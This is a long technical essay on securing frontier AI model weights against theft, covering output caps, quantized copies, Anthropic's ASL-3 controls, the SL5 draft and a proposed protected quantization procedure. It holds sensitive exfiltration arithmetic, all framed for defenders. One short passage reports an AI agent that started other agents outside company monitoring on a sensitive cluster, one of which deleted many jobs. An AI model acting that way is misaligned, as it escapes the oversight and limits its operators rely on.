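At SL3, even employees who are allowed to use the weights can't read them directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND recommends three safer forms of access and lets security teams add others.

The most restrictive option is a narrow interface that the security team has reviewed. Customers send text through it and get back tokens or their probabilities. Researchers who fine-tune the model could use two other functions. One takes the numbers that represent an input and returns the final layer's output. The other takes gradients, which indicate how that output should change, and returns the matching gradients for the input. Neither returns the weights.

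The review has to consider what people could learn from repeated use. Even a function that returns only one weight could leak the whole model if someone called it once for every weight. RAND also warns that an engineer could extract the weights by running the model with a custom loss function (the measure of error used in training).

Many research tasks need more freedom than a fixed set of functions allows. For these, RAND suggests letting authorized people run any code on the weights in a secure environment that limits total output, for example to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. The server could have one connection that only receives code and data and another that only returns results.

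Quantization matters most when someone can run any code in the environment, because they can run GPTQ, which would produce a complete 4-bit copy of the weights there within hours. The output limit then has to prevent them from sending that copy out.

The third form of access is an isolated network. Engineers can run any code and produce unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room. People can take out only what they remember or write on paper. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work but expensive and hard to expand, and notes that checking people for hidden electronics may get harder. Quantization makes little difference here, as with other physical theft.

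RAND also limits how many people get each kind of access. Up to 100 could run code under an output limit, 50 could work on the isolated network, and 20 could copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy, such as one for a new data center. These rules would disrupt existing work, because popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights.

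### Why four bits, and why ten times smaller

For output limits, RAND advises that "one should assume 4-bit weights when calculating model weight size", even if the developer stores the model at higher precision, because a thief could reduce each weight to four bits before copying it. RAND based this advice on the "decent performance" of 4-bit models in 2024. The tests described earlier are stronger evidence for it.

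RAND's other reason is that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights might be dangerous, though it cites no test of this. Such a partial copy would probably do much worse in general use but might keep some narrower skills.

RAND also expects people to find further ways to shrink a useful copy. It therefore recommends a large safety margin, for example by assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory, and preferably less.

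Assuming a tenfold reduction in size is less cautious than it sounds, because the savings from quantization and partial copying multiply. A quarter of the weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up only a sixteenth of the space of the 16-bit original. If a copy keeps every weight, a tenfold reduction from 16 bits leaves 1.6 bits per parameter, somewhat below the two bits that currently seem plausible for a thief who can retrain the model.

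The tenfold rule also gives odd results for models that are already at 4 bits. A one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 500 GB in memory. A tenth of that is 50 GB, or 0.4 bits per parameter, which is less than half the size of a partial copy with a quarter of the weights. For the same model stored at 16 bits, the rule would give 200 GB. Starting from the number of parameters, as in the earlier advice on 4-bit releases, avoids this inconsistency.

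### How long a transfer takes under the caps

The table shows how long the one-trillion-parameter model from the first section would take to transfer under a yearly cap, excluding the small overhead for scales. The 1 percent cap is RAND's example for SL3, and the 5 percent cap is its example for SL4. Both are calculated here as percentages of the 16-bit size.

| Copy | Size | 1% cap (20 GB a year) | 5% cap (100 GB a year) |
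|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 2 TB | 100 years | 20 years |
| 4-bit copy | 500 GB | 25 years | 5 years |
| One-tenth of the original | 200 GB | 10 years | 2 years |
| A quarter of the weights, at 4 bits | 125 GB | 6 years | 15 months |

The SL3 cap applies only to people running their own code on the weights. The SL4 cap is looser, but it covers every connection out of the protected systems, including the answers sent to customers. SL4 also requires hardware to enforce the cap, for example with cables that can carry only so much data, so an intruder who takes control of the server's software can't raise it. RAND says setting the percentage more accurately needs further research.

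A thief who needed two years to transfer a frontier model's weights might end up with a model worse than one available for free. Less than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4, DeepSeek released R1, a stronger model, as a free download. The transfer would also have to go unnoticed the whole time. Even if the defender had only a 0.1 percent chance of noticing it each day, the chance of noticing it within two years would be about 52 percent.

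The 15 months in the last row are less reassuring. A developer can't be sure that open models will match every dangerous ability of its model in that time, even though they have recently been only months behind the best closed ones.

To follow RAND's advice, the developer would calculate the cap from the effective size instead of the 16-bit size. A cap of one percent a year would be 5 GB for the 4-bit copy and 2 GB for a tenth-size copy. Under the 2 GB cap, which averages about 500 bits per second, even the tenth-size copy would take a century to send out. The 1 Mbit/s connection used in earlier examples carries about 2,000 times as much, enough for almost two full 16-bit copies a year.

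### Testing RAND's quota example

RAND also gives figures for individual researchers, some of which don't fit its 1 percent cap. Its example server returns at most 400 KB per hour, or about 890 bits per second. RAND writes "about 100 bits per second", probably meaning bytes. Over a year, the server could return up to 3.5 GB, or 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model, which is well within the cap.

RAND then suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 GB of output per month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. The server in RAND's own example could not deliver even one such quota, because 400 KB per hour is less than 300 MB per month. More importantly, one account using its full quota could take out 12 GB a year, or 1.2 percent of 1 TB, and fifty accounts could take out 600 GB, or 60 percent.

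The next table shows how long this would take for a model that occupies 1 TB at 16 bits, the size in RAND's example.

| Copy | Size | One account | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 1 TB | 83 years | 20 months |
| 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months |
| One-tenth of the original | 100 GB | 8 years | 2 months |

The quota works well against one dishonest researcher but much less well against an intruder who controls many accounts, which is plausible if the accounts share a login system. RAND's limit for this kind of access is 100 people. If each had a quota, together they could take out 1.2 TB a year, more than the entire 16-bit original.

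The aggregate cap is therefore essential. RAND describes this form of access as limiting total output, so the quotas presumably apply within that total. But a total based on 4-bit weights would leave each person very little. One percent of 250 GB is 2.5 GB a year, or about 4 MB a month for each of 50 researchers.

Four megabytes is enough for test scores, charts and a good deal of text, but not for much raw data from inside the model. If a layer produces 8,192 values for each token, storing them at 16 bits takes 16 KB per token, so 4 MB would hold one layer's values for only about 250 tokens. Researchers would have to do most of their analysis inside the protected environment and export only the conclusions. RAND acknowledges that developers may need new tools to make this practical and to keep people from using up their quotas by accident.

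### Whether rate limits work

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defense that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND doesn't say how many experts took each side.

The main argument for output limits is that model weights are unusually large. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a public post that uses *Securing AI Model Weights* as a source, contrasts weights with emails and source code. A thief can do serious damage with a few stolen emails, so limiting the amount of data that can leave does little to protect emails. A small piece of a model is probably much less useful. RAND says it isn't clear that 1 percent of the weights would be worth protecting, though it cautions that this could change.

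The cost of following the rule depends heavily on how much data the company has to send out. A typical user of a text-only service receives about 30 KB a day, or 11 MB a year, by the estimate quoted earlier. The 5 percent cap on the 2 TB model allows 100 GB a year, enough for about 9,000 such users. A company with a million users would need to divide them among about 110 protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap.

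RAND allows multiple sites of this kind, from a single device to an entire data center, and its cap appears to apply to each one separately. That makes the cap more practical for a large company but less protective if one intruder can reach several sites. An intruder who controlled 20 sites could take out as much data in a year as the full 16-bit original contains. The developer would therefore have to keep the sites independent, with separate credentials and administrators, or limit their combined output.

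The skeptics are also right that an output limit protects only the connections it covers. It wouldn't have prevented the Miqu leak, and it can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. RAND therefore treats output limits as one measure among many and calls for two independent layers of security at SL3 and four at SL4.

Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces would make this choice easier, because more people could work with a model without being able to copy it.

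Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, still supported output limits in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal for a national security program. He recommends them along with reviewed interfaces and isolated networks, but gives no new percentages. He also proposes small government-backed pilot facilities that would run models without training them. These could help settle the dispute over costs by measuring how much output real work needs.

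### Small models and ideas

RAND warns that output limits may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. A 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model, the size of the Qwen model in the agent tests described earlier, takes up about 14 GB. Under a cap of 100 GB a year, an attacker could steal it in about seven weeks. A company that applies one cap to both small and large models therefore has to base it on the smallest model worth protecting.

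Lowering the cap soon conflicts with serving customers. Five percent of the small model's 54 GB at 16 bits is 2.7 GB a year, enough for only about 250 text users. A smaller model's customers don't need less text, and a small, cheap model may well have more customers. The same percentage allows much more output for the largest models. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits, so its cap would be 280 GB a year.

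Output limits are even less useful for protecting the methods behind a model, because even a very low cap would let a written description through. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They note that some of these can be passed on in a short conversation or by letting someone see a screen. Protecting them therefore depends mostly on controlling who learns them.

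## Outbound data caps at Anthropic and in the SL5 standard

Anthropic announced its first caps on outbound data in May 2025, a year after RAND's report. They were among more than 100 security controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 under the name AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic defines its own levels. The company applied the controls as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model needed this much protection.

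Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the caps limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need either a long time or an unusual amount of bandwidth. Security systems monitor for unusual bandwidth use and can block the traffic. The cap only slows a theft, so a person or a security system must still stop it before it finishes.

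Anthropic called the caps "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls, many of which follow common industry practice. It expected to lower the limits until even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights unnoticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that the caps were a step toward this. Setting any limit had an immediate benefit because it required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

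Anthropic has not published the caps themselves, but the arithmetic behind such a cap is simple. It has to keep a complete copy from leaving before the security team can respond:

highest safe cap = size of smallest useful copy in bytes × 8 / response time in seconds

For the one-trillion-parameter model from the first section, this gives:

| Time needed to notice and stop a transfer | Cap based on the 16-bit original | Cap based on the 4-bit copy |
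|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4.4 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s |
| One day | 185 Mbit/s | 48 Mbit/s |
| 30 days | 6.2 Mbit/s | 1.6 Mbit/s |

If a company needed a day to respond to a theft and set its outbound data cap so that stealing the 16-bit weights would take a day, stealing a 4-bit copy would take about six hours.

### Attackers outside the scope of ASL-3

ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded three kinds of attacker:

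- state programs that specifically target the company
- roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can develop new attacks on unknown software flaws
- "sophisticated insiders", who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14, introduced the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month.

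These insiders are also best placed to make a compact copy, because quantizing the weights requires permission to read them. A cap can still slow them down, because it applies to everyone who sends data through the capped connection. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve each request for access to the weights, and that access expires automatically. But the company doesn't claim these measures are enough to protect against such insiders.

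Anthropic has changed its explanation for the exclusions. In 2025, it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make the excluded outside attackers much more dangerous. By February 2026, its *Risk Report* (2026) explained that the company left out nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders because defending against them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

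### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

The February report lists the caps first among ten notable security controls. Anthropic says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Another control blocks people from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

The description "multi-terabyte" doesn't specify the precision of the weights, so it isn't enough to estimate how much a thief could shrink the files. A 2 TB file could hold one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, in which case a 4-bit copy would take up about 0.5 TB. It could also hold nearly four trillion parameters at about 4 bits each, which would leave much less room for further compression.

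Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company again listed ten controls, including the caps, and excluded the same kinds of attacker, which it said no frontier developer could yet stop. It also redacted caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the caps have significant exceptions.

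The August report also gives reasons to expect more pressure on weight security. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or copy its models in other ways, for example by checking customers more strictly.

Some secrecy about these controls is reasonable. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details to avoid informing attackers, though all full-time employees can read the full version. But the company could probably say whether its caps assume 4-bit weights without helping anyone steal the weights, because RAND's advice on this point has been public since 2024.

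### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic serves Claude both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the weights also run on computers that other companies own. In late 2025, a critic argued in an online post that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. Anthropic had promised in the policy to protect strongly against corporate espionage teams, and the critic saw no exception for teams at the three cloud companies. Such a team could get physical access to the machines with an executive's backing, and the critic thought it could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

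The critic thought theft was unlikely, estimating a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would find an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic mainly questioned whether Anthropic's commitments meant what they appeared to mean.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that ASL-3 protections cover every deployment environment, with no exceptions for cloud partners, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. A second employee said the threat was out of scope, because "insiders" could include people at partner companies who are authorized to access the weights. He added that, as he understood it, partner staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorization were in scope, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He said he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

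The replies are compatible, but they leave it unclear who counts as an insider. The policy defines sophisticated insiders as people with access to *systems that process* weights, which could include many data-center staff. The second employee meant only people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he said he would push for clearer wording. The February 2026 report still uses the old definition and lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers.

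Cloud security could make the theft harder than the critic assumed. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that its own staff cannot log in to customers' systems, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. The critic replied that attacks on hardware have a long history. Neither side could settle the question from public information.

The dispute matters for outbound caps because someone who can physically reach a server may not need its network connection to steal the weights. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security controls. Its examples include audit logs, insider-threat protections and approval for access, but not outbound caps, though the list isn't exhaustive. If a partner runs the network equipment that enforces a cap, the cap also depends on that partner's reliability.

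### Weight enclaves in the SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart and colleagues, proposes much stricter caps for attackers that ASL-3 excludes from its scope. It was written for a nonprofit task force that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The first draft, dated March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips. Its acknowledged contributors include the security chief of OpenAI, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and several Anthropic employees, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

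The draft describes two layers of isolation. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet, where researchers work and AI models run experiments. The weight enclaves inside this network form the inner layer and hold every system that needs direct access to protected weights, such as the systems for training, fine-tuning and answering requests. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively.

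Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, even to the rest of the isolated network. This is a stronger design than the one Anthropic described in 2025, which relies on security systems to detect and block unusual traffic. Thiergart and colleagues also call for monitoring, but they want the cap low enough to prevent theft even when nobody notices the attempt.

Two examples from Anthropic's August report, as ai.rud.is describes it, show why such a backstop matters. In one, an employee's AI agent started other agents that ran outside the company's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out only because one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. In the other, a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities,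 some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. If a transfer is too large for the cap, staff have to carry the data on encrypted drives. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, for example, sending a 516 GB copy to a second site would take 17 months. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, and a rule that two people must authorize operations on the weights adds further protection.

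Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange very large updates. They suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical drives. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a leading state, which would make the drives unnecessary.

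### When the weights are much larger than the output

Thiergart and colleagues state that the hardware cap works only where "covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Otherwise, they require other controls, which they don't specify.

The reason is that a cap can't be lower than the output people need. If it is set exactly at that level, then

longest delay the cap can guarantee = size of smallest useful copy / required output per day

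Suppose an enclave for the one-trillion-parameter model has to send out 1 GB a day. The guaranteed delay is 2,000 days for the 16-bit original but 516 days for a 4-bit copy, a reduction of almost three-quarters. The draft bases the cap on model size without specifying a number format, so a developer could nominally satisfy the condition by using the 16-bit size. The draft should base the cap on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

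Growth in model size helps the defender, but only for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2, so its 4-bit weights take up about three-quarters as much space as K2's would at 16 bits. In this case, one generation of growth made up for most of the effect of quantization.

Shorter outputs can help even more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, combining results, and moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, sending only the answer reduces the output by a factor of 21, far more than the factor of four that a thief gains from 4-bit weights. The model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave could write the code.

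Automated research, however, could increase outbound data. The draft is meant mainly for a company whose AI models do much of its research, and those models may produce far more text than human researchers could read. If 10,000 AI agents each sent 1 MB a day out of the enclave, they would send 10 GB a day in total, and allowing that much would cut the guaranteed delay for the 4-bit copy from 516 days to 52.

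Thiergart and colleagues leave the bandwidth thresholds open, to be set according to the model's size and the expected attackers. That is sensible in a first draft, because nobody has published good measurements of how much output such an enclave needs. But until someone sets a number, a company can't use the draft to show that its cap is low enough.

### Caps for a public service

A popular chatbot can't operate under a cap designed for a research enclave. It has to send its answers to customers over the internet, which the draft's isolated network doesn't allow, and it produces too much text for the cap. One rough public estimate from 2026 put OpenAI's text output at about 1 TB a day. The table compares three levels of output for the one-trillion-parameter model. The first is that of the hypothetical research enclave, and the second assumes a service divides 1 TB equally among ten sites,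 each with its own cap.

| Copy | Research enclave, 1 GB a day | One of ten service sites, 100 GB a day | Entire service through one exit, 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 2,000 days | 20 days | 2 days |
| 4-bit copy | 516 days | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 1.15-bit copy | 144 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

These are the longest delays a cap could guarantee. Real caps also need room for busy hours, which shortens the delays. However, a thief could reach these speeds only by displacing all legitimate traffic, and customers would soon notice that the service had stopped.

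The estimate of 1 TB may also be too low. Another public estimate, extrapolated from Google's reported traffic, is 1 to 10 TB per data center per day for the largest providers in 2026. At that level, a site's daily output would be 0.5 to 5 times the size of the 16-bit original, or about 2 to 19 times the size of the 4-bit copy, and the draft's condition would clearly fail.

A cap on a public service can therefore delay a thief by hours or days, which helps only if the company detects the theft and responds quickly. If a company keeps a model in a weight enclave for research but serves the same weights to the public, a thief can steal them from the service instead. The enclave's strict cap is most useful for models that the company hasn't released.

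### Compressing answers before they leave

A developer can lower the cap without serving fewer customers if it compresses the model's answers before sending them. Text compresses well because much of it is predictable, but lossless compression shrinks model weights much less. The post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggested using this difference, and a research group that includes an Anthropic employee has since tested the idea.

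The group used a small language model to predict each token of an answer. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token that the small model gave a probability of p takes up about

−log₂(p) bits

A token with a probability of 90 percent takes up 0.15 bits, while one with a probability of 0.1 percent takes up about 10 bits. A computer outside the protected system runs the same small model, makes the same predictions and uses them to recover the text exactly.

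On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size. Versions of the small model fine-tuned for particular subjects reduced it to 9 percent, or 10 percent when the software had to choose the version from the user's prompt alone. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day would then need to send about 100 GB. With a cap that low, the guaranteed delay for the 4-bit copy in the table would rise from 12 hours to about five days. The tenfold reduction in text more than offsets the fourfold reduction in model size that a thief gets by quantizing a 16-bit model to 4 bits.

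Greater savings require changing the answer. When the researchers asked a model to rewrite its solutions to math and programming problems as briefly as possible, the compressed text was about 3 percent of the original size. In another test, a weaker model outside the protected system asked the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions and then corrected its own answer. Each reply takes one bit, compared with about 18,000 bits for a typical full answer to a competition math problem. But this method closed only 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, so it isn't reliable enough for a real service.

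Exact compression is closer to practical use, but it has drawbacks. The developer has to run an extra model on both sides of the boundary for every answer, and code or unusual text may compress less well than the conversations in the test. Images, audio and video are usually compressed already, so a service that sends a lot of them would gain much less. The developer also has to lower the cap once the traffic shrinks, because otherwise compression only creates spare capacity that a thief could use.

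## Keeping the production of quantized copies inside a protected environment

A cap on outbound data limits how fast a compact copy can leave, but the developer still has to make such copies and deliver them to the servers that answer requests. The developer can do both without giving any engineer a readable file. No published standard appears to describe how to quantize protected weights, so the procedure below is a proposal. It combines existing advice on storing, copying and running weights, mainly from RAND's 2024 report, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running models on protected hardware.

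### One job from request to deletion

Suppose an engineer needs a 4-bit copy of the one-trillion-parameter model from the first section.

1. The engineer fills in a form with the method, the number of bits, the layers to leave at 16 bits and the calibration text. The form offers only options that the security team has reviewed, and it has no field for where the output should go.
2. Two authorized people approve the request.
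3. A signed program reads the original weights inside the enclave and quantizes them, which takes about three hours on eight GPUs.
4. The program encrypts each finished piece with a new key before writing it to disk, and enters the copy in a register.
5. A second signed program loads the copy inside the enclave, runs a fixed set of tests and sends the engineer the scores.
6. If the scores are good enough, the system delivers the encrypted file to approved servers. Each server receives the key only after proving which hardware and code it is running.
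7. When the copy expires, the company destroys the key, clears the servers' memory and deletes the file.

The table separates the published advice from what this procedure adds.

| Step | Published advice | Addition for quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Reviewed interfaces to the weights (RAND) | A form for quantization settings |
| Approval | Several people approve each full copy (RAND) | Counting a quantized file as a full copy |
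| Conversion | Only tested, signed code runs in the enclave (Thiergart and colleagues) | A dedicated conversion program |
| Encryption and register | Encrypted storage and control of every copy (RAND) | Covering partial files as the job runs |
| Test results | Processing outputs before they leave (Thiergart and colleagues) | A fixed report without layer data |
| Delivery | Keys only for verified code and hardware (Pattern Labs and Anthropic) | A separate key for each quantized copy |
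| Deletion | Destroying unencrypted originals after encryption (Pattern Labs and Anthropic) | An expiry date for every copy |

The most important addition is probably to count a quantized file as a full copy of the weights. Otherwise, staff could easily see a conversion job as routine engineering that doesn't need the senior executive's approval RAND asks for.

### Two approvers and signed code

Requiring two approvers stops a single dishonest employee, or an intruder with one stolen account, from ordering a copy. Thiergart and colleagues want one of the two to be a custodian who has passed their strictest vetting. They also suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person holds all of it. The rule fails if the two people collude or if an intruder controls both accounts. It is also weaker if approvers see so many requests that they stop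 reading them.

The approvers see only the request, so they rely on the program to do what the request describes. A digital signature shows that the company approved the program and that nobody has changed it since. The signature prevents an engineer from substituting a script that saves the weights somewhere else, but it doesn't show that the approved program is safe.

Quantization software usually depends on a lot of other code. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) recalls that attackers targeted the machine-learning framework PyTorch in December 2022 through a malicious component called torchtriton. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they have so many dependencies, and says that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. A converter is easier to secure or replace than a full training platform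 because it mostly reads matrices, multiplies, rounds and writes, so a developer could reasonably write a small one of its own.

The company also has to check that the signed program matches the source code that reviewers read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which separate parties compile the same source code and compare the resulting files. If they differ, someone may have tampered with one of the build machines.

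Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could extract data by chaining approved operations that are individually safe, and that current hardware has no way to prevent this. They suggest having the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, or packaging operations into larger units that reviewers have verified as a whole. Either approach suits quantization because its steps hardly change from one job to the next.

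### A register of every copy

The security team can use a register to see which copies should exist. The entry for a quantized copy could list the parent model, the method, the bits per parameter, the file size, a cryptographic fingerprint, the approvers, the permitted servers and the expiry date. A company that serves both an FP8 version and a 4-bit version from each of ten data centers would have at least 20 copies to track, in addition to the original.

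RAND's requirements get stricter with each security level (SL). At SL2, researchers may still copy weights to other servers, but every copy must meet the same security rules. The company must either block copies that break these rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, and employees can't freely make more copies.

The register can't reveal a copy that nobody entered, so the company still has to search its storage. It should look for any large file that lacks an entry, rather than for files that match the original's fingerprint or size, because quantization changes both. It should also compare the register with the enclave's own record of which jobs ran.

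Partial files from interrupted jobs need entries too. Training has the same problem with checkpoints, the snapshots that let a run resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls a checkpoint "a portable copy of the model" and finds that widely used security standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. The same treatment would also make sense for the storage that quantization jobs use.

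Data can also remain in a GPU's memory after a task. Guo and Tomlinson note that if the system doesn't clear this memory properly, the chip's next user may be able to read what is left. The conversion program should therefore wipe the memory before releasing the GPUs.

RAND also suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, so that opening it triggers an alarm. A fake 4-bit file would be a natural choice, but RAND reports that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

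Giving each copy its own watermark could help trace a leak. The conversion program would have to add the watermark after rounding, or at least check that it survived rounding. Each watermarked file would also have a different fingerprint and need its own entry.

### Keys tied to approved hardware

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to a thief who doesn't have the key, however small the file is. The difficulty is giving the key to the servers that need it and to nobody else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the following exchange:

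1. The server starts a protected program, and the hardware measures its code.
2. The hardware signs a statement with these measurements and a one-time public key from the program.
3. A separate key service checks the statement against its list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the model's key with the one-time public key and sends it back. Only the program that made the request can open it.

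The program then decrypts the weights in memory that even the server's operating system can't read. This technique, called confidential computing, protects the weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer does.

The service that manages the decryption keys is often the weak point. If it runs in the developer's cloud account, an intruder who takes over an administrator's login can grant themselves access with a simple policy change and decrypt the weights. The developer can run the service on its own machine instead, but must then build it and secure the connection to it. A third option is to keep the keys inside the protected environment, which RAND requires from SL4 upward.

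Several mistakes can also undo the protection:

- If the key service releases keys to a program running in debug mode, an attacker can watch the program's memory.
- If a company retires a program because of a security flaw but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can run the old version and exploit the flaw.
- If many copies share one key, a single leaked key exposes all of them.
- An attacker who steals an encrypted file can keep it for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

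For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. This would suit the 16-bit original of a model that the company serves only at 4 bits, because apart from further training and research, the company needs the original only for the few hours of each conversion. The 4-bit copy is nearly as valuable, but its key has to be available much more often.

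### Existing rules for protected hardware leave out conversion

The published designs for confidential computing don't quite fit a quantization job. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only running a finished model. RAND's conditions for SL4 allow the protected code to output only the model's response, and specifically forbid it to output weights. A quantization program has to output weights, so it would break this rule as written.

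The developer could keep RAND's stricter rule for the program that answers requests and make a narrow exception for a separate program that converts the weights. This converter would output them only in encrypted form, with a key that only approved environments can obtain. Reviewers would have to examine the converter especially closely, because a single flaw in its encryption step would expose the whole model.

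At SL5, RAND proposes tamperproof devices that hold the weights and can only run or fine-tune the model. The company would therefore have to quantize the model before loading the weights. RAND's other option for SL5 is an isolated network that lets out at most 50 GB a month. A 516 GB copy would take more than ten months to leave that way, but RAND exempts weights from the limit if they leave inside one of the tamperproof devices.

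Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor, and they want the GPU to enforce both itself. Commercial confidential computing products don't claim to resist physical attacks, but RAND requires that resistance at SL4. Confidential computing is therefore a useful extra layer of security today, but it can't replace guards and locked rooms.

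### Error reports and debugging output

The engineer never receives the file but can still learn a lot about it from the job's other output. A quantization tool normally prints the error in each layer, and it can save much more detail on request. The table gives approximate sizes of these outputs for the one-trillion-parameter model, assuming it has 100,000 weight matrices.

| Output | Size |
|---|---|
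| Test scores | A few KB |
| One error figure per matrix, at 32 bits | 400 KB |
| The Hessian for one layer with 8,192 inputs, at 32 bits | 268 MB |
| Every scale, with one per 128 weights | 15.6 GB |
| The rounding error of every weight, at 16 bits | 2 TB |

The scales and the rounding errors are parts of the model. The scales make up about 3 percent of the 4-bit file, and anyone with both that file and the full list of rounding errors could approximately rebuild the original model.

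Even small outputs can leak information about the weights if an engineer can request many of them. RAND's warning about custom loss functions applies here, because a layer's error is also a number calculated from the weights. The risk is greatest when the engineer chooses the calibration text, sees precise results and can run the job repeatedly. The service should measure reported errors on a fixed text, round them to a few digits, limit the number of runs and count every report toward the outbound cap.

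Such a budget would still allow useful work. If 50 engineers shared a yearly limit of 1 percent of the 4-bit copy's size, each would have about 8 MB a month, enough for 20 of the 400 KB reports.

Crashes need separate rules because many systems save the contents of memory when a program fails, to help engineers find the cause. A GPTQ job holds a layer's weights in GPU memory while it runs, so a full memory dump could contain that whole layer. Ordinary error messages can also include values from the matrix that caused the problem. The service could send the engineer only a numbered error code and keep the full record inside the enclave.

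### The cost to engineers

Quantization usually takes several attempts. An engineer might try 20 combinations of settings, look at which layers lose the most accuracy, and give those layers more bits. At the earlier estimate of 24 GPU-hours per run, 20 runs take 480 GPU-hours, which is little compute for a frontier developer. Waiting a day for approval before each run would add almost three weeks.

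Approvers could authorize a whole series of quantization trials at once, setting the permitted methods and the maximum number of runs. The enclave would test each trial copy and delete it automatically, and only the final copy would need approval to leave. Automatic deletion matters because 20 trial copies would take up about 10 TB, and most of them would be worth stealing.

Changes to the conversion software would still be slow. At SL4, RAND calls for at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to code that handles the weights, so that others have time to object.

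Engineers can do much of the development on stand-in models outside the enclave, which the SL5 draft allows for lower-risk models. Red Hat's 2026 improvement to GPTQ, for example, showed up in tests on a small open model, so finding such an improvement doesn't require access to a secret model.

A stand-in model can miss problems that appear only in the real one. AWQ made the 405B Llama model much worse at following instructions but caused no such drop in the 70B model, so only a test of the actual 405B copy could reveal the problem. The stand-in's training also has to be similar to the real model's. Kimi K3 is large enough to represent a frontier model, but Moonshot AI trained it with 4-bit weights, so it would be a poor guide to the effects of quantizing a 16-bit model.

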